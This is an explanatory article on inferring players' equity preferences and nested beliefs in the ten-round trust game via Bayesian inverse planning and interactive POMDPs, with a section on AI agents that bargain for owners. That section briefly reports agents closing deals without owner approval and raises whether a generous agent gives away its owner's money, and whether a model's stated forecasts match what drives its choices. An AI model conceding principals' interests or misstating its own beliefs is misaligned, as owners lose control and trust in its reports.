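# Inferring an AI agent's equity preferences and beliefs about its partner from repeated choices

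## What is the observer trying to infer, and from which choices?

The multi-round trust game is a laboratory experiment in which two players pass money back and forth for ten rounds. Economists and neuroscientists use it to study how people come to trust a partner. It has also become a test case for the harder problem of inferring, from a player's choices alone, how much that player minds unequal outcomes and what that player believes about the other one. One approach is Bayesian inverse planning, in which an analyst, here called the observer, builds a model of a player who plans ahead, then works out which preferences and beliefs would most probably have led such a player to the recorded choices.

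One player is the investor and the other the trustee, and they keep these roles for the whole game. At the start of each round the investor receives 20 units of money and sends any part of it to the trustee. The experimenter triples that amount on the way. The trustee then returns any part of what has arrived, and this time nothing multiplies it. King-Casas, Tomlin and colleagues (2005), in *Getting to Know You*, adapted an older one-round game to this ten-round form so that reputations could develop. If the investor sends I and the trustee returns R, the payoffs for the round are:

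investor: 20 − I + R

trustee: 3I − R

*Bayesian Model of Behaviour in Economic Games* (Ray, King-Casas and colleagues, 2008) describes a simulated game in which the investor opened by sending 15 of his 20. The trustee received 45 and returned 30, so the investor ended the round with 35 and the trustee with 15. Each had 15 more than if the investor had sent nothing, but the investor finished 20 ahead of the trustee.

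Two players who care only about their own money should exchange nothing. In round ten, the last round, the trustee gains nothing by returning money, so she keeps whatever she receives. The investor foresees this and sends nothing. Choices in round nine therefore cannot affect round ten, so the same reasoning applies to round nine and to every round before it.

People behave differently. *Neural correlates of economic game playing* reports that in the original one-round game, all but two of 32 investors sent some of their $10, and two-thirds sent $5 or more. *Computational Phenotyping of Two-Person Interactions Reveals Differential Neural Response to Depth-of-Thought* (Xiang, Ray and colleagues, 2012) analysed 195 pairs in the ten-round game. Most investors sent more than half of their endowment, and the trustees' most common choice was an even split. Reputation explains part of this, since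 a selfish trustee benefits from looking generous while rounds remain. But *Monte Carlo Planning method estimates planning horizons during interactive social exchange* (Hula, Montague and Dayan, 2015) points out that many trustees still return an even split in round ten, which reputation cannot explain.

### A taste for equal payoffs

The usual way to put a dislike of unequal outcomes into a model comes from Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition and Cooperation*. For a player who receives x while the partner receives y, they write the utility as

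U = x − e · max(y − x, 0) − g · max(x − y, 0)

The envy weight e is the utility the player loses for each unit by which it is behind. The guilt weight g is the utility it loses for each unit by which it is ahead. Only one of the two terms applies at a time. Fehr and Schmidt assume that e is at least as large as g, and they keep g below 1 because a player with g = 1 would throw away a dollar just to shrink its lead by a dollar. Modellers of the trust game have been less strict. Hula and colleagues allow guilt weights of 0, 0.4 and 1, and they leave out envy. Xiang and colleagues also leave it out, explaining that envy had little influence on people's choices because investors were so generous and even splits so common.

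Suppose it is the last round and the trustee holds the 45 from the example, while the investor has 5 left. Without envy, her utilities for three possible returns are these:

| Trustee returns | Investor's payoff | Trustee's payoff | Utility if g = 0 | Utility if g = 0.4 | Utility if g = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 45 | 45 | 29 | 5 |
| 20 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| 30 | 35 | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 |

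Each unit she returns costs her 1 and narrows her lead by 2, so returning it is worthwhile only if g is above one half. Behaviour is much the same for all guilt weights from 0.5 upwards, which is why Hula and colleagues could represent them with a single value, 1. No guilt weight makes a return of 30 (bottom row) her best choice within a single round, because it puts her behind. The simulated trustee who returned 30 had a low guilt weight, 0.3, and would have kept everything in round ten. She was coaxing, which means returning more than self-interest in the current round suggests in order to draw larger investments later.

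### Choosing over ten rounds

To represent coaxing, a model has to account for later rounds as well as the current one. The basic tool for this is the Markov decision process, which describes a decision-maker by its possible states, the actions available in each state, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and the reward at each step. The next state depends only on the current state and action. The value of an action is the reward it brings now plus the rewards the agent can expect afterwards.

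In a partially observable Markov decision process, the agent cannot see the whole state and has to infer the rest from clues. In the trust game, the investor can see everything about the money but not the trustee's guilt weight. Such an agent carries a belief state, which is a probability for each of the states it might be in. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi (2005), in *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings*, explain the idea with a standard puzzle. A player faces two doors, one hiding a prize worth 10 and the other a tiger that means a loss of 100. Listening for a growl costs 1 and misleads 15 per cent of the time. If the player starts with no idea where the tiger is, one growl from the left raises the probability that it is on the left to 85 per cent, and a second raises it to about 97. This change in belief turns the average result of opening the right-hand door from a loss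 of 6.5 after the first growl into a gain of about 6.7 after the second.

Those percentages come from Bayes' rule, which multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis by the probability of the evidence under that hypothesis, then rescales the results so that they sum to one. The investor in Ray and colleagues' simulated game applies the same rule to the amount of money the trustee returns. He considers two kinds of trustee, with guilt weights of 0.3 and 0.7, and initially thinks they are equally likely. After the return of 30, he puts about 75 per cent on the trustee having the 0.7 weight. This means that, in his model, a trustee with that weight was about three times as likely to make such a return as one with the 0.3 weight.

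Players do not always take the option they value most, so the models use a softmax rule. The probability of each action is proportional to exp(λ × value), where λ is the choice precision. At λ = 0 every action is equally likely, and as λ grows the player almost always chooses the one with the highest value. For example, suppose the trustee in the table with g = 0.4 can only keep everything, worth 29 to her, or return 20, worth 25. She keeps everything about 79 per cent of the time when λ is one third, the setting Hula and colleagues use, and 98 per cent of the time when λ is 1.

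### What the observer has, and what it wants

The record of a game consists of ten investments and ten returns, each of which modellers usually round to one of five options. When the investor sends nothing, the trustee has nothing to return, so her choice carries no information. From this record, the observer tries to infer five properties of a player.

An observer can infer a player's equity preference, which is how much the player will give up to avoid unequal payoffs, most clearly from the final round. A trustee who still splits evenly in round ten can't be doing it to attract later investment. The observer can infer a player's belief about the partner from how the player responds to what the partner does. In the simulation, after the investor sent 15 and got back 30, he valued sending the full 20 above every other option.

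The theory-of-mind level, k, is the number of layers of "what they think I think" in a player's model of its partner. A level-0 investor learns about the trustee but does not consider that she is also learning about him. A level-2 investor has nested beliefs, or beliefs about her beliefs, and suspects that she may be managing his opinion of her. In simulations by Hula and colleagues, a coaxing trustee fools the level-0 investor until near the end of the game, whereas the level-2 investor cuts his offers soon after her returns drop.

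The planning horizon, P, is the number of future rounds a player takes into account. A trustee who looks two rounds ahead may also coax the investor, but she exploits the investor's trust too early and builds much less of it than one who looks seven rounds ahead. Low choice precision, λ, makes a player's choices more variable. A trustee who returns two-thirds, nothing and a half in response to three identical investments may have steady preferences and a low λ.

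### Two inferences about the same player

The investor and the observer both draw conclusions about the trustee. The investor does this during the game, based on what she has returned so far, because he has to decide what to send next. His mistakes therefore affect the rest of the game. The observer has the complete record of both players' choices but sees it only after the game is over, so the observer's conclusions can't affect play.

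They also infer different things. In *A model of risk and mental state shifts during social interaction*, Hula, Vilares and colleagues (2018) distinguish the properties that players learn about, mainly the partner's guilt weight, from those that players take for granted and the experimenter estimates by fitting the choices, including planning horizon and theory-of-mind level. In the earlier model, each player assumes that its partner plans exactly as far ahead as it does itself and reasons one theory-of-mind level lower.

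The observer also has to reconstruct the investor's inference, including its errors. In the simulated game, the trustee's true guilt weight was 0.3, so the investor was wrong to assign a 75 per cent probability to the guiltier kind of trustee, and the trustee had induced that mistake. An observer who read the game correctly would report that the trustee cares little about equality, that the investor thinks she is fair, and that she believes he thinks so.

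Trustees learn to predict their investor. In a separate experiment with 21 pairs, King-Casas and colleagues asked trustees in every round to guess the coming investment, and the share of guesses within one dollar rose as the game went on. This doesn't show that trustees form nested beliefs, because extrapolating well from earlier investments would produce the same improvement.

### How the method came about

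Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) named the approach in *Action understanding as inverse planning* and gave a simple demonstration. They showed 16 people short animations of a dot moving through a maze towards one of three marked goals, and stopped each one partway to ask which goal the dot was after. They also used Bayes' rule to model this inference. The probability of a goal, given the movements, is proportional to the probability that an approximately rational planner with that goal would make those movements, times the goal's prior probability. The model's predictions closely matched people's judgments. For example, when a wall had a gap but the dot went around the wall anyway, the goal straight through the gap became less likely both in people's judgments and in the model.

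Baker and colleagues acknowledged that the problem is ill-posed, because many combinations of goals and habits fit the same path, and only strong assumptions about what agents are like narrow them down. In their example, a woman who suddenly turns round in the street may be erratic, may have changed her mind, or may have finished an errand. They simplified the problem by letting their dot see the whole maze, so the observer had to infer only its goal and not its beliefs.

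A model of the trust game must include a player's beliefs about a partner who also has beliefs. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi supplied a framework for this in 2005, the interactive POMDP, which is a partially observable decision process whose hidden state includes a model of the other agent. An ordinary POMDP can treat other agents only as noise in the environment. Ray and colleagues applied the idea to the ten-round trust game in 2008 and inverted the model to classify human players from their choices. Such analyses required so much computation that they extended only about two rounds ahead, until Hula and colleagues found a sampling method fast enough for seven.

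### Why ask this of an AI agent?

Software agents now bargain with other people's money. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), agents built on the company's Claude models spent a week buying and selling the belongings of 69 employees. In the run that counted, they struck 186 deals, worth just over $4,000, without asking their owners for approval. Owners who had asked for aggressive bargaining did not get significantly better prices or more sales. In parallel runs, Anthropic gave some people a weaker model. The stronger model earned $2.68 more on average when it sold the same item, yet people rated the deals about equally fair whichever model had made them (4.05 against 4.06 on a seven-point scale). Neither the owners' instructions nor their impressions were reliable evidence of how an agent handled the money. A difference in skill is the more likely cause of the price gap, but an owner cannot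 tell from a poor deal whether the agent lacked skill or was ready to concede.

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of language models bargaining in supply chains, mainly examines whether such agents advance the interests of the firms they act for. Automation extends bargaining to supplier relationships too small for a firm to negotiate one by one, so a systematic error repeats across all of them. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) adds that a good delegate must be willing to reject a deal or prolong the talks when agreement would sacrifice its principal's interests. A high guilt weight would make an agent less willing to do either. An agent acting as trustee that returns 30 out of 45 in round three may be investing on its owner's behalf or giving the owner's money away, and the owner would want to know which before extending the agent's authority.

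An observer could ask the agent what it expects of its partner. *Social Priors* (2026) did so with language models in a one-round trust game with a $10 endowment. The model OLMo sent an unfamiliar person $3.4 on average after what the paper calls prosocial training, and $1.1 after antisocial training. When asked separately how much it would get back if it sent the full $10, it forecast $12.6 after prosocial training and $13.2 after antisocial training. The antisocially trained version therefore sent about a third as much, even though it forecast a slightly higher return. Either the two versions differ in something other than their expectations, such as how they weigh the partner's payoff or the risk, or the forecast is not the belief that drives the choice.

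## How does an agent with nested beliefs choose?

The two versions of OLMo sent different amounts while forecasting similar returns, so an observer cannot tell what drove their choices without a model of how expectations and preferences combine. A forward model takes a player's guilt weight, beliefs, theory-of-mind level and planning horizon, and gives a probability for each action the player could take next. For the trust game, modellers use the interactive POMDP.

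### A state that includes the partner

In an ordinary POMDP, the hidden part of the state is a fact about the world, such as which door a tiger is behind. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi instead use an interactive state, which pairs a physical state with a model of the other agent. In the trust game, the physical state is simple, since the investor always has 20 units to divide and the trustee has whatever she has just received. All the uncertainty is about the model of the other agent. One interactive state for the investor might be that he has 20 units and faces a trustee with g = 0.4 who considers him generous. His belief assigns a probability to each such state.

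An investor's model of the trustee can be a simple fixed rule, for example that she picks every return equally often. A richer model, called an intentional model, is itself a POMDP, with preferences, beliefs and a plan. Beliefs become nested because the modeled trustee also faces a partner, so the investor's model of her includes her model of him. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi add that no player can see or alter the partner's model directly. A trustee can therefore change the investor's opinion of her only through the returns he sees.

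Hula and colleagues build the hierarchy from the bottom, starting at level −1:

| Level | How the player sees the partner |
|---|---|
| −1 | Every guilt weight is equally likely, whatever the partner has done. The player neither learns nor plans. |
| 0 | The partner is at level −1. The player learns the partner's guilt weight from its choices. |
| 1 | The partner is at level 0, so the partner is learning about the player. |
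| 2 | The partner is at level 1, so the partner knows that the player is learning about it. |

A level-k player is certain that its partner is at level k − 1. *NestRL* (2026), which trains AI agents to work alongside people who adapt to them, builds its levels the same way and stops at level 2. In their later paper, Hula and colleagues mention an alternative in which a player spreads its belief over several lower levels, but they keep the simpler rule.

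Under that rule, at least one of the two players is always wrong about the other, because both could be right only if each were one level below the other, which is impossible. For example, a level-2 investor is right about a level-1 trustee, but the trustee takes the investor for level 0. In a Nash equilibrium, by contrast, each player's strategy is a best response to what the other actually does. Hula and colleagues regard the mismatches as an advantage, because people with limited time and attention may not reach an equilibrium in ten rounds, and their errors about each other are part of what the researchers want to measure.

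### From beliefs to a choice

The value of taking action a after a history h of earlier moves is

Q(a, h) = r(a, h) + Σ_o Pr(o | h, a) · Σ_b π(b | h′) · Q(b, h′)

Here r is the utility the player expects in the current round, o is a possible reply from the partner, h′ is the history with a and o added, and b is the player's own next action. The second term repeats the calculation for the next round, then the one after, until the player has counted P future rounds or the game ends. The player does not discount future rounds within this horizon. With P = 0, only r remains.

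The player's picture of the partner enters through the probability of each reply:

Pr(o | h, a) = Σ_g Pr(partner's weight is g | h) · π_partner(o | g, h, a)

For each guilt weight the partner might have, the player predicts what a level-(k − 1) partner with that weight would do. It then averages these predictions using the probability it assigns to each guilt weight. To make each prediction, the player solves the partner's own decision problem, which contains a level-(k − 2) model of the player, and so on down to level −1.

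Every player at every level chooses by the softmax rule, so π(a | h) is proportional to exp(λQ(a, h)). The formula for Q also uses π, so a player expects to choose imperfectly in later rounds too. It values those rounds by averaging over its possible choices, weighted by their probabilities, instead of assuming it will make the best one.

Programmers can easily make the mistake of letting an agent's wish for something make that thing more likely. Chandra, Ragan-Kelley and colleagues (2026), in *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought*, describe a model in which Zoe wants to find Ali but does not know which bar he has gone to. If this is coded in a natural way in a general probabilistic language, they meet almost every time, because Zoe's wish to find Ali changes the probability of where he is. The same mistake in the trust game would let an investor's hope for a generous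 trustee make the trustee more likely to be generous. Chandra and colleagues use a language called memo, which keeps an agent's choices separate from its beliefs and rejects programs in which an agent acts on something it doesn't know. They point to a memo version of the interactive POMDP for a player in the trust game.

### Why the recursion has to stop

In principle, an agent's beliefs about its partner's beliefs can be nested forever. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi explain that a program can then approach the optimal action but never finish computing it. A perfectly optimal agent would have to model a partner who is modelling that same agent, and this self-reference leads to an impossibility result much like Gödel's incompleteness theorem.

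Stopping at a finite level makes the problem solvable, but solving it still takes a lot of computation. If a player considers M models of its partner at each level, a level-k problem requires solving on the order of M^k ordinary POMDPs. With three guilt weights and four levels, that is 81 POMDPs, each with its own tree of possible futures. For games of fixed length, the general problem is PSPACE-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve using memory that grows polynomially with the problem's size. In 2026, Chandra and colleagues still described it as often intractable.

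There is also a psychological reason to stop early. Hula and colleagues cite work suggesting that people take about 1.5 steps of nested reasoning on average. But a player who stops at level k can badly mispredict a partner who reasons further.

### Making the trust game small enough

Hula and colleagues limit the investor to sending 0, 5, 10, 15 or 20 units, and the trustee to returning nothing, a sixth, a third, a half or two-thirds of what she receives. She has no choice when he sends nothing, so each round has 21 possible outcomes, which still allows about 17 trillion sequences over ten rounds.

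The three guilt weights are 0, which represents values up to 0.3; 0.4, which represents values between 0.3 and 0.5; and 1, which represents values from 0.5 upwards. The planning horizon P is 0, 2 or 7, where 2 represents horizons of one to three rounds and 7 represents four to nine. The choice precision λ of one third comes from the data of Xiang and colleagues. In the first round, an investor expects about 18 units each from the current round and every further round he plans, so with P = 7 his values reach about 144. With values this large, a much higher λ would make his choices almost deterministic.

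Players learn only about each other's guilt weight and treat the partner's level and horizon as given. Letting them infer those as well would be, in the paper's words, "radically harder".

### The trustee's last round

Suppose the investor sends all 20 in round ten. The trustee now has 60 and he has nothing. Her utilities for the five possible returns are these:

| Trustee returns | Investor's payoff | Trustee's payoff | Utility if g = 0 | Utility if g = 0.4 | Utility if g = 1 |
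|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 60 | 60 | 36 | 0 |
| 10 | 10 | 50 | 50 | 34 | 10 |
| 20 | 20 | 40 | 40 | 32 | 20 |
| 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 40 | 40 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

For any return R up to 30, her utility is 60(1 − g) − R(1 − 2g). The factor (1 − 2g) changes sign at g = 0.5, so her best choice switches from keeping everything to splitting evenly as g rises past 0.5, just as it did when she held 45. At g = 0.5, every such return gives her a utility of 30.

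The softmax rule turns these utilities into probabilities. With λ at one third, the trustee with g = 0 keeps everything 96 per cent of the time, and the one with g = 1 splits evenly 93 per cent of the time. The trustee with g = 0.4 is much harder to predict, because each extra 10 she returns, up to an even split, lowers her utility by only 2. She keeps everything 52 per cent of the time, returns 10 in 27 per cent of cases and 20 in 14 per cent, and splits evenly in 7 per cent.

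A level −1 trustee behaves this way after a full investment in any round, because she never looks ahead. Suppose an investor expects such a trustee, thinks her three possible guilt weights are equally likely, and looks only at the current round. If his own guilt weight is 0, keeping all 20 units is worth 20 to him, sending 10 is worth 15.2, and sending all 20 is worth 12.7, so he prefers to keep everything. If his guilt weight is 1, the same options are worth 0, 14.4 and 12.4, so he prefers to send 10, even though his beliefs about the trustee are the same.

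### How the investor learns

In Hula and colleagues' model, each player's belief about the partner's guilt weight is Dirichlet-multinomial. The investor keeps a count for each of the three possible weights, and each count starts at 1. After every return, he adds to each count the probability that a trustee with that weight would have made that return. The probability he assigns to each weight is its count divided by the sum of the three counts.

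Suppose a level-0 investor sends 20 in the first round and gets 30 back. He adds almost nothing to the count for g = 0, about 0.07 to the count for g = 0.4 and 0.93 to the count for g = 1. His beliefs move from a third each to 25, 27 and 48 per cent. Bayes' rule, which multiplies instead of adding, would put 93 per cent on g = 1 after this one round. The researchers kept the additive approximation for consistency with Xiang and colleagues, and it makes investors slow to reach a firm view. After nine even splits in a row, the belief in g = 1 is still only 78 per cent.

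This investor also forgives easily. After seven even splits, he gives g = 1 a probability of 75 per cent. If the trustee then keeps all 60 units, that probability falls only to 65 per cent. Even if the investor has no guilt himself and considers only one round at a time, sending all 20 of his units is still better than keeping them, because he expects 21 back. A trustee who understands how the investor learns can exploit this.

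### Levels that behave identically

A level-0 trustee believes that her investor is at level −1 and that he never learns, so she expects her returns to have no effect on what he sends later. She therefore gains nothing by planning ahead and behaves just like a level −1 trustee.

Hula and colleagues prove that this extends to higher levels. A level-1 investor expects a level-0 trustee, and a level-0 investor expects a level −1 trustee. Those two trustees behave alike, so the two investors do too. A level-2 trustee expects a level-1 investor, who behaves like a level-0 one, so she plays exactly as a level-1 trustee does. The same reasoning applies at each higher level, so investors differ only at levels 0, 2, 4 and so on, and trustees only at levels 0, 1, 3, 5 and so on.

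The proof relies on three features of the game: the trustee moves second, each round starts afresh, and neither player can change the other's guilt weight. Where these conditions hold, no amount of data can distinguish a level-1 trustee from a level-2 one. Ray and colleagues had not noticed this equivalence, and their method classified almost all simulated level-1 trustees with low guilt as level 2.

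For a level-0 player, only the set of past exchanges matters, not their order, because the counts reach the same totals in any order. This reduces the computation, since ten rounds can produce about 30 million different sets of exchanges but 17 trillion sequences.

### Why a selfish trustee shares

From level 1 upwards, a trustee knows that the investor is judging her, so she may earn more by returning money to coax him into investing again. Suppose he has sent 20 in round nine, and in round ten he will send either everything or nothing. If g = 0, splitting the resulting 60 evenly costs her 30 now, while another full investment would bring her 60 in round ten. The even split is worthwhile if it raises the chance of that investment by more than 50 percentage points.

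For a trustee with a guilt weight of g = 0.4, keeping everything is worth 36 and an even split is worth 30, so she gives up only 6 by sharing. Another full investment is also worth 36 to her, so sharing is worthwhile if it raises the chance of one by more than a sixth. A little guilt thus greatly reduces what she gives up to coax the investor. This helps explain why the patient exploiters in Hula and colleagues' simulations have a guilt weight of 0.4, while trustees with no guilt tend to take too much too soon.

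Over a whole game, coaxing can be very profitable. If the investor sends 20 every time, and the trustee splits evenly for nine rounds and keeps everything in the tenth, the trustee finishes with 330 units and the investor with 270. Ten even splits would have given them 300 each. Without any investment, the investor would have had 200 and the trustee nothing, so the investor still gains even though the trustee cheats at the end.

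A trustee with g = 1 can coax too, although she doesn't plan to exploit anyone. She would split evenly anyway, so to coax she has to return more than half, 40 out of 60. This lowers her utility by 10 units, which she can recover if it persuades a hesitant investor to send more.

Coaxing requires a level of at least 1 and a horizon P of at least 1. With P = 0, the trustee counts only the current round. With P = 2, she counts at most two further investments, so she has less reason to protect the investor's trust than a trustee who counts up to seven.

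### Searching the future by sampling

Even with these simplifications, a player with P = 7 faces about 38 billion possible sequences from the current round to the end of its horizon. *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* (Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz, 2009) presented an early way around this problem, a particle filter that replaces a full belief with a sample of possible partners, each with her own sample of models of the player. The sample is the same size at each level, so the total still grows exponentially with the depth of nesting. *Dynamic Particle Allocation to Solve Interactive POMDP Models for Social Decision Making* (Vallam, Ahuja and colleagues, 2019) applied this filter to a repeated game in which people pay into a common pot, and reduced the computation by using larger samples for the partners whose contributions were hardest to predict.

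Hula and colleagues adapted a different technique, Monte Carlo tree search, which plays out many imagined games and looks most closely at the promising ones. Each imagined game goes as follows:

1. The program draws a guilt weight for the partner from the player's current belief and keeps it fixed for the whole imagined game.
2. At points it has visited before, it chooses the player's actions by softmax, with a bonus for actions it has seldom tried.
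3. When it reaches a new point, it adds that point to the tree. It then estimates what follows with a quick playout by level −1 players, who usually take the best immediate option and sometimes choose at random.
4. It adds up the utilities and updates the average value of every action along the path.

Drawing the weight once, at the start, is called root sampling. The program may then not need to update the player's belief at each later point, because the games that reach that point already contain the guilt weights in the right proportions. For example, if 3,000 games begin with a full investment, 1,000 for each guilt weight, the probabilities above imply that about 932 of the trustees with g = 1 split evenly, along with 71 of those with g = 0.4 and almost none of those with g = 0. About 93 per cent of the games that reach an even split therefore have a trustee with g = 1, which matches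 the result from Bayes' rule.

This shortcut helps less than it could in the trust game. Hula and colleagues calculate the player's beliefs with their additive rule instead, and the program must also explicitly calculate how the imagined partner learns about the player during the game.

The method is still much faster than the grid calculation in earlier studies, which worked through every possible history. At P = 2, with 10,000 imagined games, it ran 200 times as fast. With 25,000 imagined games, first-round choice probabilities were within about 0.1 of their final values, even for players who looked nine rounds ahead. The researchers chose a horizon of seven rounds because play was almost identical at P = 7 and P = 9, and P = 7 took half the time.

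Hula and colleagues' later program does not use sampling. It stores the solutions for lower levels and reuses them for higher ones, so computing time grows only in proportion to the level. Computing time still grows exponentially with the planning horizon, P, so they limit planning to four rounds ahead. They found that P = 4 reproduces the main patterns seen at P = 7, and that levels above 4 add no new kinds of behaviour.

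### What simulated players do

Hula and colleagues ran 60 complete games for each pairing of player types, 8,100 in all. Some of the typical results are these, with each player's settings in the order k, g, P:

| Pattern | Investor | Trustee | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation | 2, 1, 7 | 1, 1, 7 | Trust builds quickly, and the investor trims his offers near the end |
| Coaxing to cooperate | 0, 0.4, 7 | 1, 1, 7 | Generous returns draw larger investments |
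| Coaxing to exploit | 0, 1, 7 | 1, 0.4, 7 | The investor trusts her until close to the end |
| Failed exploitation | 2, 1, 7 | 1, 0.4, 7 | The investor cuts his offers soon after her returns drop |
| Mismatched horizons | 2, 1, 2 | 1, 0.4, 7 | The trustee exploits the investor for almost the whole game |
| Greedy breakdown | 2, 0, 7 | 1, 0, 7 | Early cooperation collapses and does not recover |

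Two guilty players cooperate whether they plan two or seven rounds ahead, but they build trust faster and earn significantly more together when both plan seven. Their cooperation also survives a few poor offers, partly because their beliefs change slowly. Under strict tit for tat, those offers would set off retaliation. But the far-sighted level-2 investor never quite rules out that his partner has a guilt weight of 0.4, so he reduces his offers before the last rounds even when she would have split them fairly.

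A level-0 investor assumes that the trustee doesn't plan. Under that assumption, an even split is about 13 times as likely from a trustee with g = 1 as from one with g = 0.4, so he takes it as strong evidence of guilt. A level-2 investor is more cautious because he knows that a trustee with g = 0.4 may split evenly to coax him. If she would do so in round three almost as often as a guilty trustee would, her even split is very weak evidence of guilt. When he faces an exploiter, he remains undecided on average between the two values of g, which is enough to protect him from the worst of the exploitation.

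A higher level does not protect an investor who plans only two rounds ahead. In the fifth pairing in the table, the investor understands that the trustee may be coaxing him, and she underestimates him by taking him for level 0, yet she still exploits him for almost the entire game. Hula and colleagues attribute this to her longer planning horizon, which lets her deceive him more consistently. His assumption that she plans only two rounds ahead, as he does, probably contributes. He expects a self-interested trustee with that horizon to reveal her self-interest early, so when she keeps sharing, he is likely to take it as a sign of guilt.

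Greedy investors (g = 0) behave differently depending on their level. At level 0 they send very little, even when the trustee tries to coax them. By the end they believe that she is guilty, but this doesn't change what they do, so an observer would be wrong to take their small investments as a sign of distrust. At level 2 they cooperate at first, but if the trustee is also greedy, she soon takes too much and the exchange breaks down.

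### Partners who take offence

In the games so far, a player's opinion of its partner can change, but its preferences and way of choosing cannot. Hula and colleagues later allowed these to change by letting players become irritated. A fully irritated player has no guilt, considers only the current round and ignores everything it has learned about its partner. A player's choices mix this behaviour with its normal behaviour. The irritated share starts at zero, rises by a fixed amount whenever the partner gives less than expected, and falls by the same amount whenever the partner gives more. Some players know that a partner may be irritable and try to work out how irritable, while others never consider it.

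The later model also multiplies the money an investor keeps by a risk weight, ω, so the investor's payoff becomes ω(20 − I) + R. An investor with a high ω sends little even to a trustee he expects to be fair.

In one simulated game, the researchers forced the trustee to make a poor return in round two. The investor's irritated share rose to 0.5, and he retaliated in round three. The trustee knew that investors can be irritable. She raised her estimate of the probability that this one was irritable from 50 to 58 per cent and made a better return than he expected, and cooperation resumed. In a second game with the same opening, the trustee did not consider irritation and did not try to repair the damage. The investor's irritated share reached 1, his investments stayed low for the remaining rounds, and both players earned far less than they could have.

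## How does the observer work back from choices to preferences and beliefs?

Hula and colleagues simulated play by setting each player's guilt weight, level and horizon and running the forward model. An observer of a real game has to infer those settings from the player's choices. The observer runs the forward model once for every combination of settings the player might have and compares how probable each combination makes the recorded choices.

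### The probability of a whole game

Let b₀ be the player's starting belief about the partner, before either has moved. The probability of the player's ten choices, called the likelihood, is

Pr(a₁, …, a₁₀ | g, k, P, b₀) = Π_t π(a_t | h_t, g, k, P, b₀)

Here h_t is everything the player has seen before choosing in round t, and π is the softmax probability of the action it took. Ray and colleagues inverted their model with a product of this form. To compute the factor for round six, the observer starts a simulated player with the belief b₀ and feeds it the partner's actual moves from the first five rounds, updating its belief after each one. The observer then solves the simulated player's planning problem for round six and looks up the probability of the action the real player took.

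The observer can fit the investor and the trustee separately, even though each has a model of the other, because a player's choice depends only on its own settings and what it has seen. When fitting one player, the observer takes the partner's moves as given. In any round where the investor sends nothing, the trustee's factor in the likelihood is 1.

Multiplying ten probabilities gives a tiny number, so modellers add their logarithms and reverse the sign. A lower score means a better fit. Choosing at random among five options in every round would score 16.1, which Hula and colleagues use as the benchmark for a useful fit.

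Bayes' rule turns the likelihood into a posterior, the probability of each combination of settings given the game:

Pr(g, k, P, b₀ | game) ∝ Pr(a₁, …, a₁₀ | g, k, P, b₀) × Pr(g, k, P, b₀)

This formula contains two priors that are easy to confuse. The last factor is the observer's belief, before the game, about how common each kind of player is. b₀ is the player's starting belief about its partner, which the observer is trying to infer.

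For each candidate combination of g, k, P and b₀, the procedure is as follows:

1. Start a simulated player with the belief b₀.
2. Solve its planning problem for the current round and convert the values into choice probabilities.
3. Record the log probability of the action the real player took.
4. Update the simulated player's belief with the partner's real move.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the game ends, and add up the log probabilities.

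The observer adds the log of each candidate's prior probability to its total, then converts the results to posterior probabilities that sum to one. If only the guilt weight is of interest, the observer then sums the posterior over all values of k, P and b₀ for each guilt weight.

### One inference worked through

The last round is the simplest case. A trustee who has just received a full investment holds 60 units and has no later rounds to plan for, so her level, horizon and beliefs no longer affect her choice. If the observer knows her choice precision, g is the only unknown.

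Suppose she returns half. With λ at one third, her utilities give this choice a probability of 0.00004 if g = 0, 0.07 if g = 0.4 and 0.93 if g = 1. If the observer considered the three weights equally likely beforehand, the posterior probability of each weight is its number divided by the sum of all three, which is 1.003. The posterior is therefore 0.93 for g = 1, 0.07 for g = 0.4 and almost zero for g = 0. This calculation uses Hula and colleagues' settings, but they do not carry it out.

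The result depends on the assumed precision, λ. With λ at one quarter, a trustee with g = 0.4 splits evenly more often by chance, so the posterior probability that g = 1 falls to 0.89. With λ at 1, that probability rises above 0.99.

### One answer or a distribution

Researchers usually report a single best combination for each player. A maximum likelihood estimate is the combination that makes the observed choices most probable, regardless of the observer's prior. A maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate is the peak of the posterior, so it also depends on the prior. A full Bayesian analysis keeps the whole posterior rather than picking one combination.

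Suppose that the trustee keeps all 60 units. This has probability 0.96 if g = 0 and 0.52 if g = 0.4, so the maximum likelihood estimate is 0. Suppose the observer also knows from earlier games that 60 per cent of trustees have g = 0.4 and 20 per cent have each of the other two weights. The MAP estimate is then 0.4. In the full posterior, g = 0.4 has a probability of 62 per cent and g = 0 has 38 per cent, so it is risky to rely on either estimate alone.

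The trust-game studies use maximum likelihood. Xiang and colleagues report using it, as do Hula and colleagues in both of their papers. Ray and colleagues call their estimate maximum a posteriori (MAP), but their printed formula maximises the likelihood, which gives the same answer as MAP only if every combination is equally probable beforehand. Maximum likelihood can give two players the same label even if that label fits one player far better than any alternative and the other only marginally better.

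Maximum likelihood also favours complicated models, because an extra setting can never make the best fit worse. The later model of Hula and colleagues, which includes irritation and risk, has seven settings per player, fitted to only ten choices. They compare models using a score that doubles the negative log-likelihood and adds a penalty for each setting. With ten choices, the penalty is about 0.46 per setting, on a scale where random choice scores about 32. They also run likelihood-ratio tests, which check whether the fit improves more than it would by chance. A full Bayesian comparison needs no separate penalty, because a model with many settings spreads its prior over all their possible values, including those that fit badly.

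### What it means to infer a belief

The observer uses the investor's choices to estimate his starting belief about the trustee and his theory-of-mind level. It then uses the model's learning rule to calculate his belief in each later round, such as round six, rather than inferring that belief directly from his choices.

In Hula and colleagues' first model, even the starting belief is fixed: every player starts with a probability of one third on each guilt weight. The model therefore assigns the same belief to any two investors with the same level, horizon and precision who have seen the same moves, even if their actual beliefs differ. The researchers' plot of a simulated investor's growing confidence that his partner is guilty shows a consequence of the model and the settings they chose for the simulation. Ray and colleagues fit the starting belief, so their observer could distinguish an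 investor who started out suspicious from one who started out trusting.

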